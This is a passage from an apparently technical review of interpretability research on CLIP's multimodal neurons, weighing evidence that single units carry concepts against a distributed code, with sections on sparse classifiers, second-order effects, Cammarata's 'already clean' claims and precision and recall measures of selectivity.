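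Goh and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. They chose a unit and searched for the text that would give it the highest weight, by repeatedly changing the text and keeping the improvements. For a unit they had labelled "shocked", one result began with "omg!", and for a "happy" unit the results included "have a smile so bright like this". They picked the published texts from a set of 28, so these examples don't show how often the method works. However, the labels came from what activates the units, while the texts came from how the units affect the score. When the two agree, the unit responds selectively to a concept and also connects pictures of it with captions about it.

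However, the formula is linear, so the same score can also be written as a sum over rotated axes that each mix many units. Any direction with a nonzero weight contributes to the score in the same sense as a unit does. The model's use of a unit therefore supports the case for units only if the sum has unusually few terms, or unusually meaningful ones, when written in terms of units.

### ImageNet with three units per class

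To test how few units are needed to recognise a class, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the units' activations to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with most of its weights held at zero. Each class used three units on average. The layer has 2,560 units, so the classifier had about 3,000 nonzero weights out of a possible 2.56 million. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

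The weights were easy to interpret. A bird unit counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and jays, and a string instrument unit for violins, banjos and plectrums. Other units supported several dog breeds or a range of classes related to water. These groupings roughly reproduce part of WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes, though CLIP was not trained on that hierarchy.

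A top-five score of 56.4% is compatible with units that identify groups such as birds or dogs but do little to separate a jay from a magpie. A classifier might always find the right group of nine similar classes but be unable to tell them apart. If it picked its top five at random from those nine, it would include the right class 56% of the time. The real classifier's errors need not follow this pattern, but top-five scoring can count an answer as correct when the units have identified only the group.

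The result shows that a few units per class contain a lot of information about what is in a picture. It does not explain the 43.6% of images for which five guesses were not enough, or how CLIP makes finer distinctions. For their work on misleading labels, Goh and colleagues used a linear classifier on RN50x4 that got 74.2% of unaltered images right with its first guess. That classifier presumably used far more weights, so much of the information that separates classes lies outside the three best units. Because they trained the sparse classifier after CLIP was finished, it shows what someone can read from the units, which may differ from what CLIP uses to match images with captions.

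### Emotions as sums of units

The work on emotions comes closer to CLIP's own computation, because it takes the weights from the text encoder. English has many more words for emotions than the image encoder has emotion units, yet the model can connect pictures with the rarer words. Goh and colleagues wanted to know how. They put words from a published wheel of emotions into three sentences, such as "i am feeling" followed by the word, and calculated the weight that each sentence gives to each unit. They then used another sparse classifier to find the units whose weights best distinguish one emotion from the others. This produced combinations such as

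- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- jealous = success + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

The published sums are tidier than the raw results because units that respond to bigrams (short sequences, such as a pair of letters) were removed by hand.

Because the bilinear formula is only an approximation, the researchers also tested the real model. They gave it a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top last-layer unit from each combination, and confirmed that the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. This intervention rules out the possibility that the unit merely tends to be active when something else raises the score.

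The equations combine units, but the check tested only one unit at a time, so it can't show that "relaxed" and "grumpy" together favour "bored" over other words. Raising the unit for "relaxed" alone would presumably raise the score for "relaxed" as well as for "bored". Any direction with a positive weight would also pass the check, so passing doesn't distinguish a unit from other such directions.

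The combinations are persuasive because their terms make sense. Someone who had seen only the images that activate the relaxed and grumpy units could guess why both have positive weights for a caption about boredom. Some terms reflect less well on the model. The weights for "pressured" include a unit for Asian culture, those for "confident" include one for being overweight, and those for "embarrassed" include one for the years 2000 to 2012. Goh and colleagues interpret the last as a sign that the text encoder treats the period as embarrassing, but an opponent could equally take it as evidence that the unit represents more than a period.

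The combinations also partly support the opposing view. Boredom has no unit of its own in this account, and the grumpy unit contributes to at least two emotions, so the code is sparse rather than local. This supports the view that units are meaningful parts, but weakens the claim that concepts generally have one unit each.

Goh and colleagues summarised all the emotion weights with two factors, which roughly matched two standard dimensions in psychology, how pleasant an emotion is and how much arousal it involves. Each factor is a weighted combination of many units, so at least some of the meaningful structure in this layer lies in directions that no single unit captures.

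Arithmetic on activations also supports the case for single units. Subtracting the activations for an image of the word "Man" from those for "King" and adding those for "Woman" sometimes gives a result close to the activations for "Queen". Goh and colleagues found that this works in some cases if they first mask units that respond to spelling, such as one for the ending "-ing". In those cases, removing particular units separates some of a word's spelling from its meaning, which would be harder if every unit carried a bit of both.

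### Were the units just convenient?

Both the ImageNet classifier and the emotion combinations depend on searching thousands of units for the most useful ones. There are billions of possible triples, so perhaps some would work for any class even if no unit represented anything in particular, and people then found meanings for the selected units.

Suppose the unit axes were convenient but arbitrary, so that the direction for a class pointed at random relative to them. Its cosine with any given one of the 2,560 units would typically be about 0.02 (1/√2,560). The best-aligned unit would usually have a cosine of only about 0.07, and the best three together would account for about 1.4% of the direction's squared length. If the activations otherwise varied equally in all directions, a classifier restricted to those three units would get only about 12% of the separation between classes that the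 full direction provides, so it would probably do much worse than 56.4%.

But real activations don't vary equally in all directions. Units for related things are active together, and a few common themes may account for much of the variation, so even an arbitrary axis might carry some useful information. The proper control would be to rotate the activations at random and train the same classifier, with three nonzero weights per class, on the rotated axes. Goh and colleagues do not report this control, so the objection still partly applies to their main result.

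The way the classifier reuses units gives them a better answer. It could have used unrelated units for eagles, jays and albatrosses, but it uses one that also responds to birds in general. Such a search tends to find the same units for similar classes whatever the axes are, but the images that activate the unit separately support its label. A merely convenient mixture would not be expected to look like a bird detector.

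Bu and Gandelsman ran two experiments without choosing units to suit a class's labels. In one, they ranked the units of RN50x16 by the size of their strongest contributions across 1,000 images, kept the top 10% for every image, and replaced the contributions of the rest with their averages. They did the same with pairs of a unit and an attention head. Accuracy was about 38 percentage points lower with the top units than with the top pairs.

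This result would also be expected if each concept relies on its own few units. No fixed tenth of the units could then serve 1,000 classes, because removing a butterfly unit would leave the butterfly classes without their best evidence. The comparison is also uneven. The pooling layer has 48 heads, so 10% of the pairs amounts to almost five heads per unit on average, and the top pairs could in principle include part of every unit. The experiment does show that the model doesn't depend on one small set of units for everything, but the case for single units doesn't require such a set.

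Their other experiment used unit–head pairs chosen in advance. They selected the five pairs whose output directions were closest to the text embedding of "yellow" and tested them on a dataset of car photographs. The pairs' contributions to the model's output had an average correlation of 0.85 with the presence of yellow cars. For "convertible", the correlation was 0.71. The selection used only the model's weights and a word, so nobody could have tuned it to the photographs. But the experiment covers only two concepts and uses only parts of units' contributions, so it is a partial answer.

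### The same units in different models

Goh and colleagues found multimodal units in all the CLIP models they examined, and every model had a unit for Trump and one for Australia. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separate training runs to put the same concept on a single unit. The team did not find a UK unit in every model, however, and where it was missing, a Europe unit seemed to cover the country. Africa had several units in some models and only one in others.

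The arithmetic for arbitrary axes also applies to the Trump unit. Suppose that an image of Trump activates this unit at 30 standard deviations and that the other units vary independently. A random direction gives the unit a weight of about 0.02, so the image would move the activation along that direction by only about 0.6 standard deviations, which variation in the other units would hide. Related units, such as those for politics, would increase this shift somewhat. Even so, it is very hard to see how an arbitrary axis could respond so strongly and selectively to Trump in one model, let alone in each of the models.

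This makes chance an unattractive explanation, but it doesn't show that each unit carries exactly one concept. Features could align only loosely with units, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where each feature used a pair of units. Some directions that mix several units could also be at least as meaningful as single units.

The models are not fully independent either. OpenAI trained all of them on the same kind of data, so any concept prominent in the captions had a good chance of becoming prominent in each model. The developers also shared one model that had learned to generate captions word by word, without the matching task, and Goh and colleagues thought its features looked fairly similar. The units therefore probably don't depend on the matching loss. At least some kinds of features also recur outside CLIP. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*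 (2024) mentions research on "rosetta" neurons, which capture similar features in different vision networks.

Which concepts get their own unit seems to be partly random. For people, Goh and colleagues suggest that it depends on how often a person appears in the data and how strongly the public reacts to them. This fits the toy networks, in which frequent and important features are the most likely to have their own units. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit. In the models they studied, some units respond weakly to her but more strongly to other things. The amount of attention that English-language captions give to each region may also explain why Africa, with about 15% of the world's population at the time, had only about 4% of the region units in RN50x4.

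Frequency does not explain everything, as the difference between Australia and the UK shows. Goh and colleagues suspect that units vary more between models when a concept belongs to a natural larger group. The UK can share a unit with the rest of Europe, whereas Australia, as both a country and a continent, has no obvious larger group. This explanation is sensible, but they developed it after seeing the result and have not tested it on other countries.

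A model without a UK unit presumably still recognises Big Ben, which raises the question of whether a model needs a dedicated unit to represent a country. Goh and colleagues warn against inferring that a model cannot represent an African country just because it has no unit for it. If models with and without a UK unit recognised British scenes equally well, the unit would be only one of several ways to represent the country. Goh and colleagues do not report this comparison.

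### Searches in other models

The original multimodal units were channels in ResNets. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) studied units in transformers. They optimised images to activate individual units and compared them with the ImageNet photographs that activated the same units most. For one MLP unit in layer 10 of a CLIP transformer, the optimised image showed what look like skulls and tombstones, and the photographs showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For another unit in the same layer, the optimised image showed a disco ball, and the photographs showed loudspeakers, a record player and a performer.

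Ghiasi and colleagues did not find such broad ideas in transformers trained only to classify images, where units responded to single objects or common backgrounds, so learning from captions is a plausible cause. However, they did not test images of the words "death" or "music", so they did not show that these units are multimodal in the sense used for the ResNets. They also present selected examples without estimating how common such units are.

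Ghiasi and colleagues' method gave clear pictures for MLP units but mostly failed for the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention layers use to decide what information to move. They attribute this to size. An MLP block in their main model has 3,072 units per patch, while the other vectors have only 768 coordinates, so more features have to share each one. But MLP units also pass through GELU, a nonlinear function, and the coordinates of keys, queries and values do not pass through one of their own. The same failure would be expected if a privileged basis helped features align with units, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

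Researchers later looked for multimodal neurons in models that describe images in words. In models such as LLaVA, an image encoder passes its output through a projection to a large language model, which writes the text. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied MLP units in the language models of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For each noun in a generated caption, they multiplied each unit's activation by the weight with which its output directly supports that noun, and ranked the units by the result. For a picture of a church, the top-ranked unit in LLaVA supported "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche".

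Across five images with the same noun, usually more than 20% of the top 100 units were the same in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP. Pan and colleagues also changed the output weights of the top units for "cat", which turned LLaVA's caption of a white cat asleep in a tree into "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". After similar edits based on one picture of a bird, the model also called the bird in a second picture a cat or a horse, depending on the edit, but its description of a waterfall didn't change. Adding noise to five top units disrupted another caption, but adding it to five random units did not.

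These edits show that a small number of units can control a word. The evidence that the units are specific is weaker, because Pan and colleagues defined each unit's related words as those the unit supports most. That definition almost guaranteed the large difference they found between each unit's scores for related words and its scores for random words (2.33 against 0.01 for ten words in LLaVA).

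Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified all 352,256 MLP units in LLaVA 1.5's language model. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept the 50 examples that activated each unit most. An example counted as visual if the unit was clearly active on more than four image patches, as textual if it was clearly active on more than two pieces of text, and as multimodal if both were true. They then assigned units to types based on the share of their examples in each type, and repeated the analysis on 458,752 units in InternVL 2.5.

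| More than 80% of the unit's examples are | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Textual | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | about 69% | about 70% |

In LLaVA 1.5, 5.5% is still more than 19,000 units. In both models, these units were more common in later layers, which fits the idea that the language model first processes images and text separately and then combines them. Many of the units that Xu and colleagues inspected responded to matching content, such as pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnuts".

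All of these units belong to a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about CLIP. An encoder processes the image patches before the language model receives them, so a unit that connects a patch with a word may reflect what the encoder or the projection learned, or what the language model had already learned. These units are also "multimodal" in a different sense, because they respond to image patches and to the model's input or output text, while CLIP's multimodal units respond to words that appear in a picture.

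The classification by Xu and colleagues also doesn't require the image and the text to share a concept. One of their multimodal units responds to both doughnuts and carrots. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each of 800 clearly multimodal units, then used the explanations to predict the units' activations. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real activations. When they gave GPT-4o randomly chosen examples instead of the ones that activated the unit most strongly, the correlation was 0.175, so most of the correlation did not depend on the strongest examples.

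## The case that such units are exceptions in a distributed code

Someone who thinks that CLIP's code is distributed can accept that the Trump unit exists and that the model uses it. On this view, most concepts CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own, most units contribute to several concepts, and anyone who explains the model one unit at a time will miss most of what it represents.

Whether units like the Trump unit are exceptions depends on whether one counts units or concepts. The 500,000 search queries behind CLIP's training data include grammatical words and synonyms, so they give only a rough idea of the number of concepts. RN50x4's last convolutional layer has 2,560 units, about 0.5% of the number of queries. Even if Goh and colleagues are right that 76% of these units are interpretable, nearly all concepts could still lack a unit.

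### Concepts without a unit

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Goh and colleagues, who discovered the multimodal units. They think the model represents most people through combinations of units, which often have related meanings. They count the Trump unit's weaker response to Mike Pence as part of how the model represents Pence. They found no unit for the actress Jennifer Aniston, although a unit for "Friends", the television series she starred in, responds to her.

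Some units contribute to concepts that their labels don't mention. A unit that responds mainly to jails and imprisonment helps represent "persecuted", and one that responds most strongly to question marks helps represent "curious", "interested" and "inquisitive". A combination of units can also have associations of its own. When Goh and colleagues combined the units that respond to Russia on a map, the combination responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that became a symbol of white nationalism in the United States.

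All these cases are compatible with the idea that CLIP represents concepts as short, readable sums of units. San Francisco is harder to explain that way. Researchers at OpenAI ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify those taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They searched for a San Francisco unit but did not find one, and the city did not seem to break down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the model represents it as a direction that mixes many units, or as some more complicated shape in activation space.

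This is an anecdote about a failed search, and "California" plus "city" is only the most obvious combination to try. The model might recognise San Francisco from bridges, steep streets and a style of house, with separate units for each. In the bilinear approximation, the caption "San Francisco" must give every unit some weight, so a direction for the city exists, but the researchers could not find a short description of it in terms of units.

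### Why some units combine odd concepts

The "conjoined" unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip suggests that concepts don't always share a unit at random. Another such unit responds to both Christmas and "ass". Goh and colleagues place these units midway between those that detect one simple property, such as a string of letters, and those that detect several independent things.

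They suggest two explanations besides coincidence and leftovers from early training. The model may still confuse the words under some conditions, such as when the letters are very large. Or joining concepts like this may be an efficient way to fit many of them into one layer, as in superposition.

The distributed view predicts efficient packing, and Philadelphia and the Philippines would be good candidates for it because they seldom appear in the same picture. If conjoined units are instead a flaw left over from early training, they would not show that the layer is short of units. One could compare these explanations by checking whether conjoined units become rarer as training continues or as the layer gets wider, but Goh and colleagues report no such test.

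### How far combinations go

The usual argument for a distributed code is that there are too many concepts for one unit each. If every concept used a pair of units instead, 2,560 units would provide about 3.3 million pairs, or more than six for each of the 500,000 queries. But a layer doesn't have to choose between the two schemes. It can reserve some units for single concepts and use combinations of the rest:

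| Units with one concept each | Units left for combinations | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,560 | 3.3 million | 2.8 billion |
| 640 | 1,920 | 1.8 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1,280 | 1,280 | 819,000 | 349 million |
| 1,920 | 640 | 204,000 | 43 million |

In the last row, three quarters of the units are each reserved for one concept, which is close to the share that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable. The other 640 units still form far more triples than there were queries. These counts show that a layer can't have a separate unit for every concept, but they don't rule out separate units for some concepts.

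The table also overstates how much a layer can usefully represent. Suppose an image contains five concepts, each represented by a separate pair of units. The ten active units form 45 pairs, 40 of which represent concepts that may not be in the image. Activation strengths could help distinguish the real pairs from the false ones, but a code with many active concepts still needs much spare capacity.

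A more serious weakness is that a model can distinguish many more concepts than it has separate features for. With 100 units for colours and materials and another 100 for objects, it could represent 10,000 combinations, such as a yellow car or a wooden boat, even if each unit had only one meaning. A defender of single units can therefore accept the counting argument and reply that the remaining concepts are sums of features that each have their own unit. Defenders of the distributed view need evidence about how the model represents those features to answer this.

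### Tracing one unit's effect in a transformer

Gandelsman and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of this kind, for MLP units in CLIP's transformers. They mainly studied ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. They had to deal with two problems in measuring what a unit contributes.

A unit affects the output most directly by adding its activation, multiplied by a fixed vector of output weights, to the residual stream. The final embedding comes from the class token, so this *direct effect* depends only on the unit's activation at that token. In CLIP, the direct effects of the MLP layers are almost the same for every image, so they can't explain much about how the model tells images apart.

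An alternative is *ablation*, which here means replacing the unit's activation with its average and running the rest of the model as usual. The resulting change in the output is the unit's *indirect effect*. But networks often compensate for missing parts, and Gandelsman and colleagues say that many units in CLIP encode the same concept. Ablating one unit may therefore change the output very little, even if the model normally relies on it.

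They therefore measured a route between these two. A unit writes to the vectors for image patches, attention heads in later layers copy some of this information to the class token, and the class token determines the embedding. The *second-order effect* of a unit in layer *l* on image *I* is the sum of its contributions along this route:

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K} \big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

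Here *p*ᵢ is the unit's activation at position *i*, where position 0 is the class token and the others are patches. The number *a*ᵢ is the weight that head *h* in layer *l′* gives to that position when it updates the class token. The matrix *W*ᵥₒ transforms what the head copies, and *P* maps the result into the embedding space. If the activation at one patch is 3 and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.2, the unit adds 0.6 times the fixed vector *PW*ᵥₒ*w* through that head. The formula above omits layer normalization, a rescaling step that Gandelsman and colleagues correct for. It also omits the unit's effects on later heads' attention weights and on later MLP units.

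Replacing the second-order effects of all the units in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images shows how much those effects matter. Accuracy dropped most when this was done in layers 8 to 10. In a larger transformer, ViT-L/14, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

For layer 9 of ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy was 29.6% after removing the second-order effects and 52.3% after ordinary ablation. Accuracy is higher after ordinary ablation because later layers can partly compensate for it. Removing second-order effects changes only the final sum, so later layers cannot compensate.

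This is good evidence that the model can compensate for missing information, but it doesn't show how the units in layer 9 divide up concepts. Because the experiment ablated them all together, the compensation must have come from elsewhere in the network. Redundancy also doesn't imply a distributed code, since ten units that each responded only to dogs would be redundant but would each still have one meaning.

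### Selective units can still mix concepts

Two of their other findings seem to favour single units. The second-order effect of a typical unit matters for less than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept each unit's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the others. Accuracy fell significantly when they instead replaced the effect on only the 100 images where it was largest. But they did this for all the units in a layer at once, so an individual unit could be less selective than the result suggests.

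A unit also pushes the embedding in roughly the same direction whenever it has a large effect. For each unit, Gandelsman and colleagues calculated the main direction *r* of its largest effects, then replaced every effect with a multiple of *r* plus a constant. ImageNet accuracy barely fell, so classification depends little on the variation outside this direction. In layer 9, the main direction explained 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for indirect effects.

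Neither finding shows that a unit has only one meaning. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 equally common classes, so a unit could respond to every image in 20 of them, such as limousines, suits and bullmastiffs, without exceeding 2% of the images. Its single direction could also be the sum of the directions for all 20 classes, in which case every activation would raise the scores of all 20 captions.

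A model can still give the right answer when each unit pushes the embedding towards more than one concept. Suppose one unit pushes it equally towards "limousine" and "suit", and another pushes it equally towards "limousine" and "yacht". If both are active at strength 1 and the three text directions are at right angles to each other, "limousine" scores 2 while "suit" and "yacht" score 1 each. The two units together identify the limousine, although neither could do so alone. Both units could be rarely active, and each could have only one output direction.

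### The words in a unit's direction

To interpret the directions, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote each one as a weighted sum of text embeddings. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the texts one at a time, choosing whichever best matches the part of the direction that earlier texts left unexplained. The candidates were the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 texts for each unit, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy.

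The top words for unit 2914, the limousine unit, were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The top descriptions for unit 600 included a compact sleeping bag, a camper van towing bicycles and a jumping Border Terrier.

Gandelsman and colleagues call the units polysemantic because of lists like these, but some of their examples are more coherent. The descriptions for unit 4 are of falling snow and extreme weather, and its leading words include "snowy" and "frost". Those for unit 391 are mostly of wooden things, such as a sled and a cutting board, and its words include "woodworking" and "cedar". Even for unit 2914, limousines, pinstriped suits, celebrities and yachts could all belong to a topic such as wealth, though the bullmastiff is hard to place. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report what share of units mix unrelated concepts, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate it.

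They also combined the word lists of the units that were active on particular images. On each image, 29 to 59 units in layer 9 were active, less than 2% of the layer. The combined words described the objects well, but to their surprise, the top word for each image came from the lists of only one or two active units. If the code were fully distributed, one would expect the same word to appear in many lists. However, the algorithm may choose "boat" for one unit and "yacht" for another, so units with different words could still share a concept.

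Another of their experiments used many more units for each concept. To separate objects from their backgrounds, they took the 200 units from layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the object's name and averaged their activations at each patch. This method classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on attention heads. The result shows that information about an object's position is available across many units, but not that the model needs all 200.

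### Pictures that exploit shared units

If concepts share units, a picture of one thing might make CLIP favour something unrelated. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with pairs of classes, such as dog and deer. They took the 100 units whose directions most affected the choice between the two classes. They then selected 25 words from these units' word lists, choosing words that favoured the wrong class but were not synonyms for it. A language model wrote scenes that combined these words with the right class, and an image generator drew them. In their illustration of the method, "elephant" shares units with "dog", so a picture of a cat with an elephant might make CLIP choose "dog".

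They generated 100 images for each pair and repeated this three times, removing images by hand if the right object was missing or the wrong one was present. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that CLIP misclassified. "Similar words" means the words came directly from the text encoder, without using any units.

| Right class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Indirect effects | Similar words | Random units |
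|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The comparison with similar words is the most useful because it suggests that the units reveal confusions that are hard to predict from the words' meanings. Most of the success rates are low, though, and for birds and frogs the difference is small compared with the variation between repetitions. The random units were drawn from the model's own units, so a test with rotated axes would be needed to tell whether units mix concepts more or less than other directions do.

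### Mixed does not mean arbitrary

A unit can mix several concepts and still align more closely with each of them than a random direction does. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models. If a unit in a layer of 2,560 units mixes four concepts equally, and the directions for those concepts are at right angles, its cosine with each is 0.5, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Even a unit that mixed 100 such concepts equally would have a cosine of 0.1 with each. Goh and colleagues say that in their experience single units in CLIP are more interpretable than random directions, but they give no measurements.

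*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that mixed units do not prove superposition. Features that lie at an angle to the unit axes could also explain them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists two other explanations: the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may compose a representation without having separate features.

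Some evidence suggests that explanations of language models in terms of units can be fairly compact. Arora and Wu (2026) question the common belief that units are a poor basis for tracing circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. According to de Varda and colleagues, the circuits that Arora and Wu traced through MLP units are as sparse as circuits built from features that a separate network learned.

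All this makes it harder to dismiss units as an arbitrary choice of axes. But it does not show that San Francisco has its own unit, and a proponent of the distributed view can accept that units are better than random directions while still holding that most concepts require several units.

### Are the concepts really unrelated?

Nick Cammarata, who labelled the images for Goh and colleagues, has since challenged the idea that units mix unrelated concepts. His essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, draws on work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as attributing the early evidence for polysemantic units to ordinary and mostly fixable problems, not superposition. He argues that what looked like arbitrary packing was mostly "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one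 pattern and develops related offshoots during training. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives the example of a unit in a language model that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

Cammarata's main example from vision is unit 4e:55 of Inception v1, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Goh and colleagues had used the same unit as an example of one that detects two distinct things. They considered whether it might respond to something cats and cars share, but concluded that it detected both because its feature visualizations showed a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the metal of a car. Cammarata now thinks cats and cars share a V shape that the unit responds to. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings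 Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the unit does still detect cats and cars. This brings the two accounts closer together, since the V shape may explain why the unit responds to both, even if the unit also responds to other features.

Cammarata also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each unit's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 units. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's units. thezvi cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary. A technical paper was still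 to come when the essay appeared.

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also doubts that describing a unit's main role can guarantee a complete picture of what it does in combination with other units.

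The same disagreement could arise over CLIP's conjoined units. The unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip looks a lot like recursive generalization from a shared spelling to a city, a country and a name. One could say that it has a single function that has broadened, or that it represents three concepts. Either way, when a photograph of Philadelphia and one of the Philippines activate the unit equally, the model needs other units to tell them apart.

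## How selective the units are, in CLIP and in the human brain

Calling a unit a "Trump unit" suggests that it is active only for images of Trump and that it is active for all of them. The images that activate it most are evidence about the first claim, but only at the highest activations. They give no information about the second, because they exclude any pictures of Trump that failed to activate the unit.

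### Precision and recall

Suppose an image activates a unit when it pushes the unit's activation above some threshold. *Precision* is the share of activating images that show the concept, and *recall* is the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit.

Imagine a collection of 1,000,000 images, 100 of which show a certain person. A unit that responds to this person might behave as follows:

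| Threshold | Images of the person above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Low | 90 | 9,910 | 0.9% | 90% |

No threshold in the table makes the unit an almost perfect detector. At the high threshold it misses 40 pictures of the person, and at the low one more than 99% of the images that activate it show something else. The 20 images that activate it most could still all show the person, and someone who saw only those would think the detector was almost perfect.

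Precision also depends on how often the person appears in the collection. If it had 10,000 pictures of the person and the unit responded to them in the same way, precision would be about 99% at the high threshold and 48% at the low one. A unit for someone who appears often will therefore look more selective than an equally good unit for someone who appears rarely.

This matters for the Trump unit because Trump was prominent in captions when OpenAI collected its data. More than 90% of images above 30 standard deviations are related to him, but this measures precision at a very high threshold and doesn't show what share of all pictures of Trump reach that threshold. Goh and colleagues warn about this. Most images have activations near zero, so any pictures of Trump that the unit missed would be hidden among a huge number of other images. In the example above, ten pictures of the person are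 below the low threshold, along with about 990,000 other images, and a sample of a few dozen would almost certainly contain none of those ten.

Their comparison of public figures is more informative about recall, because it starts from pictures of a person and then measures the unit's response. But the pictures were clear photographs of faces at a microphone, which are probably among the easier cases.

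### What the measures of selectivity capture

Researchers were arguing about such measures before CLIP existed. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, because other researchers had reported that some of its hidden units detect objects. They recorded thousands of units on the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly, and compared several measures:

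| Measure | What it calculates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | whether every image of a class activates the unit more than every other image | a single exception counts as failure |
| Precision of the top 60 | largest share of the 60 top images that belongs to one class | ignores all weaker responses |
| Class selectivity index | difference between the mean activation for one class and for the rest, divided by their sum | can be high for a unit that responds to several classes |
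| Recall at perfect precision | share of a class that activates the unit more than any image from another class | one stray image can lower it a lot |
| Maximum informedness | highest value, over all thresholds, of recall plus the share of other images below the threshold, minus 1 | ignores how rare the class is |

The class selectivity index is especially easy to misread because a unit that responds equally to ten unrelated classes can get almost the highest possible score. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common classes, and a unit has a mean activation of 10 for ten of them and 0 for the others. For any one of the ten, the mean over the remaining 999 classes is about 0.09, so the index is (10 − 0.09)/(10 + 0.09), or 0.98.

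In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. No unit in any layer met the localist standard. The highest recall at perfect precision was 8%, for a unit that responded to monarch butterflies, so at least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did. The results were similar when 5% of the images above the threshold were allowed to come from other classes.

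For another butterfly unit, the measures gave very different results. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified monarchs in the dataset, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found that more than 99% of the images above the threshold with the highest informedness showed something other than monarchs.

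Two of these figures make the unit look worse than it is. If only 60 images pass the threshold and there are 1,241 butterflies, recall cannot exceed 4.8%, however good the unit is. And informedness (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) favours low thresholds when a class is rare. In the invented example, it is 0.60 at the high threshold and 0.89 at the low one, so choosing the threshold with the highest informedness would mean choosing the low one, where 99.1% of the images that pass show something else. Monarchs were only 0.17% of the images, and the unit's informedness of 0.82 means that it separates them fairly well from most other images.

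The 8% figure is harder to explain away. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they admit that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. Their weaker claim, that top images and high index values exaggerate selectivity, doesn't depend on how the term is defined.

These measures would be harder to apply in full to CLIP, because recall requires knowing which images show the concept. Every ImageNet picture has a label, but nobody has marked every image in CLIP's data that is "related to Trump". Later studies of CLIP have therefore tended to go back to using top images. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) scores coordinates in ViT-L/14 by the entropy of the features in their top images, which is 0 if they all show one feature and increases as the features become more varied. Like precision, this score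 doesn't account for images that show the feature but don't activate the coordinate strongly. The paper also scores the outputs of the MLP blocks, which go straight into the residual stream, rather than the MLP units that pass through GELU and have a privileged basis.

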